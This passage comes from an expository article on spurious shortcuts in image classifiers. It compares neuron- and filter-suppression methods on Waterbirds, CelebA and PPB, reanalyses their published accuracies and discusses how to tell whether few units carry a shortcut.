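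The method raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues emphasize that it needs no group labels for the original training data. But they choose the rate by checking whether the worst-performing group has changed, which still requires images with known groups.

The retrained copy shows that a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs is enough to recognize the background, but not how many units contribute to that sum. That number depends on the coordinates we use. In the example with four units, the water signal appears equally on all four axes. If we rotate the axes so that one measures $(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4)/2$, that axis carries the whole signal and the three perpendicular axes carry none. The count drops from four to one, although the network computes the same thing.

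Counting along the original axes still makes sense for someone who wants to delete channels, because each of those axes corresponds to a channel. Even if the count is one in rotated coordinates, deleting a single channel might not remove the shortcut.

### Choosing units by the errors they are linked to

Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to find filters that made a face classifier less fair. The network, a SqueezeNet with 2,976 filters, was trained on CelebA to label faces as male or female. They tested it on PPB, a dataset they describe as representing black women, black men, white women and white men equally. They used half of PPB to estimate each filter's contribution to accuracy, then held the filters with the most negative values at their mean output. On the other half, accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA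 fell only slightly.

They don't say how many filters they removed, only that it was many fewer than the 105 removed by neuron conductance, the gradient-based alternative, which raised the average to just 88.7%. The number is therefore below 3.5% of the network, but could still be several dozen.

The published accuracies also suggest that the removal lowered accuracy for men. If the four groups are equal in size, an average gain of 6.8 points means that their gains add up to 27.2 points. Black women alone gained 27.2 points, so the changes for the other three groups must add up to about zero. Ghorbani and Zou report a substantial gain for white women as well, so the two groups of men together must have lost about as much as white women gained.

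This looks like a shift toward the answer "female", the kind of side effect in the last column of the invented table. Removing a shortcut from dark skin to "male" should have helped black women and white men, whom it misleads, and hurt white women, whom it helps. The classifier might instead have relied on a feature that the four groups don't separate, such as hairstyle. The filters harmed accuracy on black women, but the results don't show that they carried a shortcut based on skin colour. The calculation also depends on the groups being equal in size.

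Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, also start from errors, but they need no group labels. They examine the last hidden layer, which has 2,048 units in a ResNet-50. For each unit $i$ and class $y$, they calculate

$$\delta_i^y = \operatorname{median}(a_i \mid \text{class } y,\ \text{misclassified}) - \operatorname{median}(a_i \mid \text{class } y,\ \text{correct})$$

Most misclassified landbirds are on water, so a unit that responds to water tends to be more active on them than on correctly classified landbirds. This gives the unit a positive score for landbirds. Likewise, a unit that responds to land gets a positive score for waterbirds. Zheng and colleagues set every unit with a positive score for any class to zero, retrain the last layer, and repeat both steps over the course of training. The units with the highest scores responded mostly to water backgrounds for the landbird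 class and to land backgrounds for the waterbird class, as intended.

| | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Last layer retrained with balanced classes, no units suppressed | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| The same, with units suppressed | 92.2% | 83.1% |

The middle row separates the effect of suppression from that of retraining, which a plain before-and-after comparison would not do. Suppression accounts for about half of the gain on Waterbirds and most of it on CelebA, so the suppressed units affect how the network classifies examples from the rare groups.

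Zheng and colleagues don't report how many units they suppress. Even if they did, we couldn't infer how many carry the shortcut, because the rule selects even units with scores barely above zero. If each score were independently as likely to be positive as negative, three-quarters of the units (1,536 of 2,048) would have a positive score for at least one of the two classes, even in a network without any shortcut. The rule could also select a unit that detects webbed feet, because landbirds that activate it are more likely to be mistaken for waterbirds.

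In an artificial example from Zheng and colleagues, each input had three numbers: one with proper evidence for the class, one with a shortcut and one with noise. They knew that only one number carried the shortcut, but their method suppressed the noise as well. The retrained classifier did much better on its worst group, because losing the noise did not hurt it.

The paper's mathematical analysis also suggests that the units left after suppression still carry the shortcut. In a simplified linear network where each unit mixes proper evidence with the shortcut, suppression and retraining leave the total weight on the shortcut unchanged but bring the weight on the proper evidence closer to its ideal value. The network improves because it uses the proper evidence more.

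Retraining can also undo a partial suppression. When Zheng and colleagues multiplied the selected units' outputs on CelebA by 0.2 instead of zero, worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, compared to 73.0% with no suppression and 87.3% with full suppression. (These networks used half of the validation images for retraining, so the figures differ from those in the table.) A last layer that receives a fifth of the original signal can restore it by multiplying the weight by five, but no weight can restore an output of zero.

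### Losing class evidence along with the shortcut

These experiments show that a small intervention can greatly change accuracy on rare groups, but not that a shortcut is usually stored in a few units. The channels that You and colleagues removed seem to have held exceptions to the shortcut, and the weight that Hakemi and colleagues edited could counteract a shortcut carried by any number of units. There is no published count for the face classifier or NeuronTune. A claim that only a few units carry a shortcut would be convincing if removing those units, without retraining, raised test accuracy on both rare groups, while removing random sets of the same size did not.

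Removing too few units can miss a shortcut that other units also carry, but removing too many can damage features the network needs. Hakemi and colleagues tested their method on a network that labels handwritten digits as odd or even. They tried to make it forget one digit at a time while still handling the others. This worked for every digit except 3, which the network continued to recognize to some extent. They suggest that 3 has no high-level features of its own because it shares them all with 8. Similarly, if the unit that responds to water also helps to detect a duck's outline, removing it will damage both the shortcut and the evidence for the bird.

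The two probably overlap more in some datasets than in others. Hakemi and colleagues compared two-dimensional maps of the last layer's features and found the shortcut easier to separate on Waterbirds than on CelebA, where sex and hair colour were more intertwined. This fits their other results, since CelebA required a higher rate and had lower worst-group accuracy after the edit. On a third dataset, of cats and dogs, they found that raising the rate too far made a different group the worst-performing one and eventually ruined the classifier.

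An engineer can't tell from average accuracy whether useful evidence has been lost. With NeuronTune, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 94.4%, but some loss is expected even if only the shortcut is removed, because the background predicts the bird in most images. In the invented model, removing the background evidence alone lowers accuracy on each class by seven points when 95% of the birds are on their usual background. If the network will always work under those conditions, removing the shortcut makes it worse. Hakemi and colleagues make a similar point about seagulls, which really are more common at sea, and argue that engineers should be able to choose how far to suppress a feature.

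A fifth group of images would help separate the two kinds of loss. The birds in Waterbirds are cut-outs, so the experimenter could paste them onto plain grey, where the shortcut provides no evidence either way. In the invented model, accuracy on these images is $\Phi(1.25)$, or 89%. Removing the background evidence leaves it unchanged, while removing half the bird evidence lowers it to 73%. Real networks may react oddly to grey backgrounds because their training data did not include any, so the experimenter should compare each pruned network with the intact one on the same grey images.
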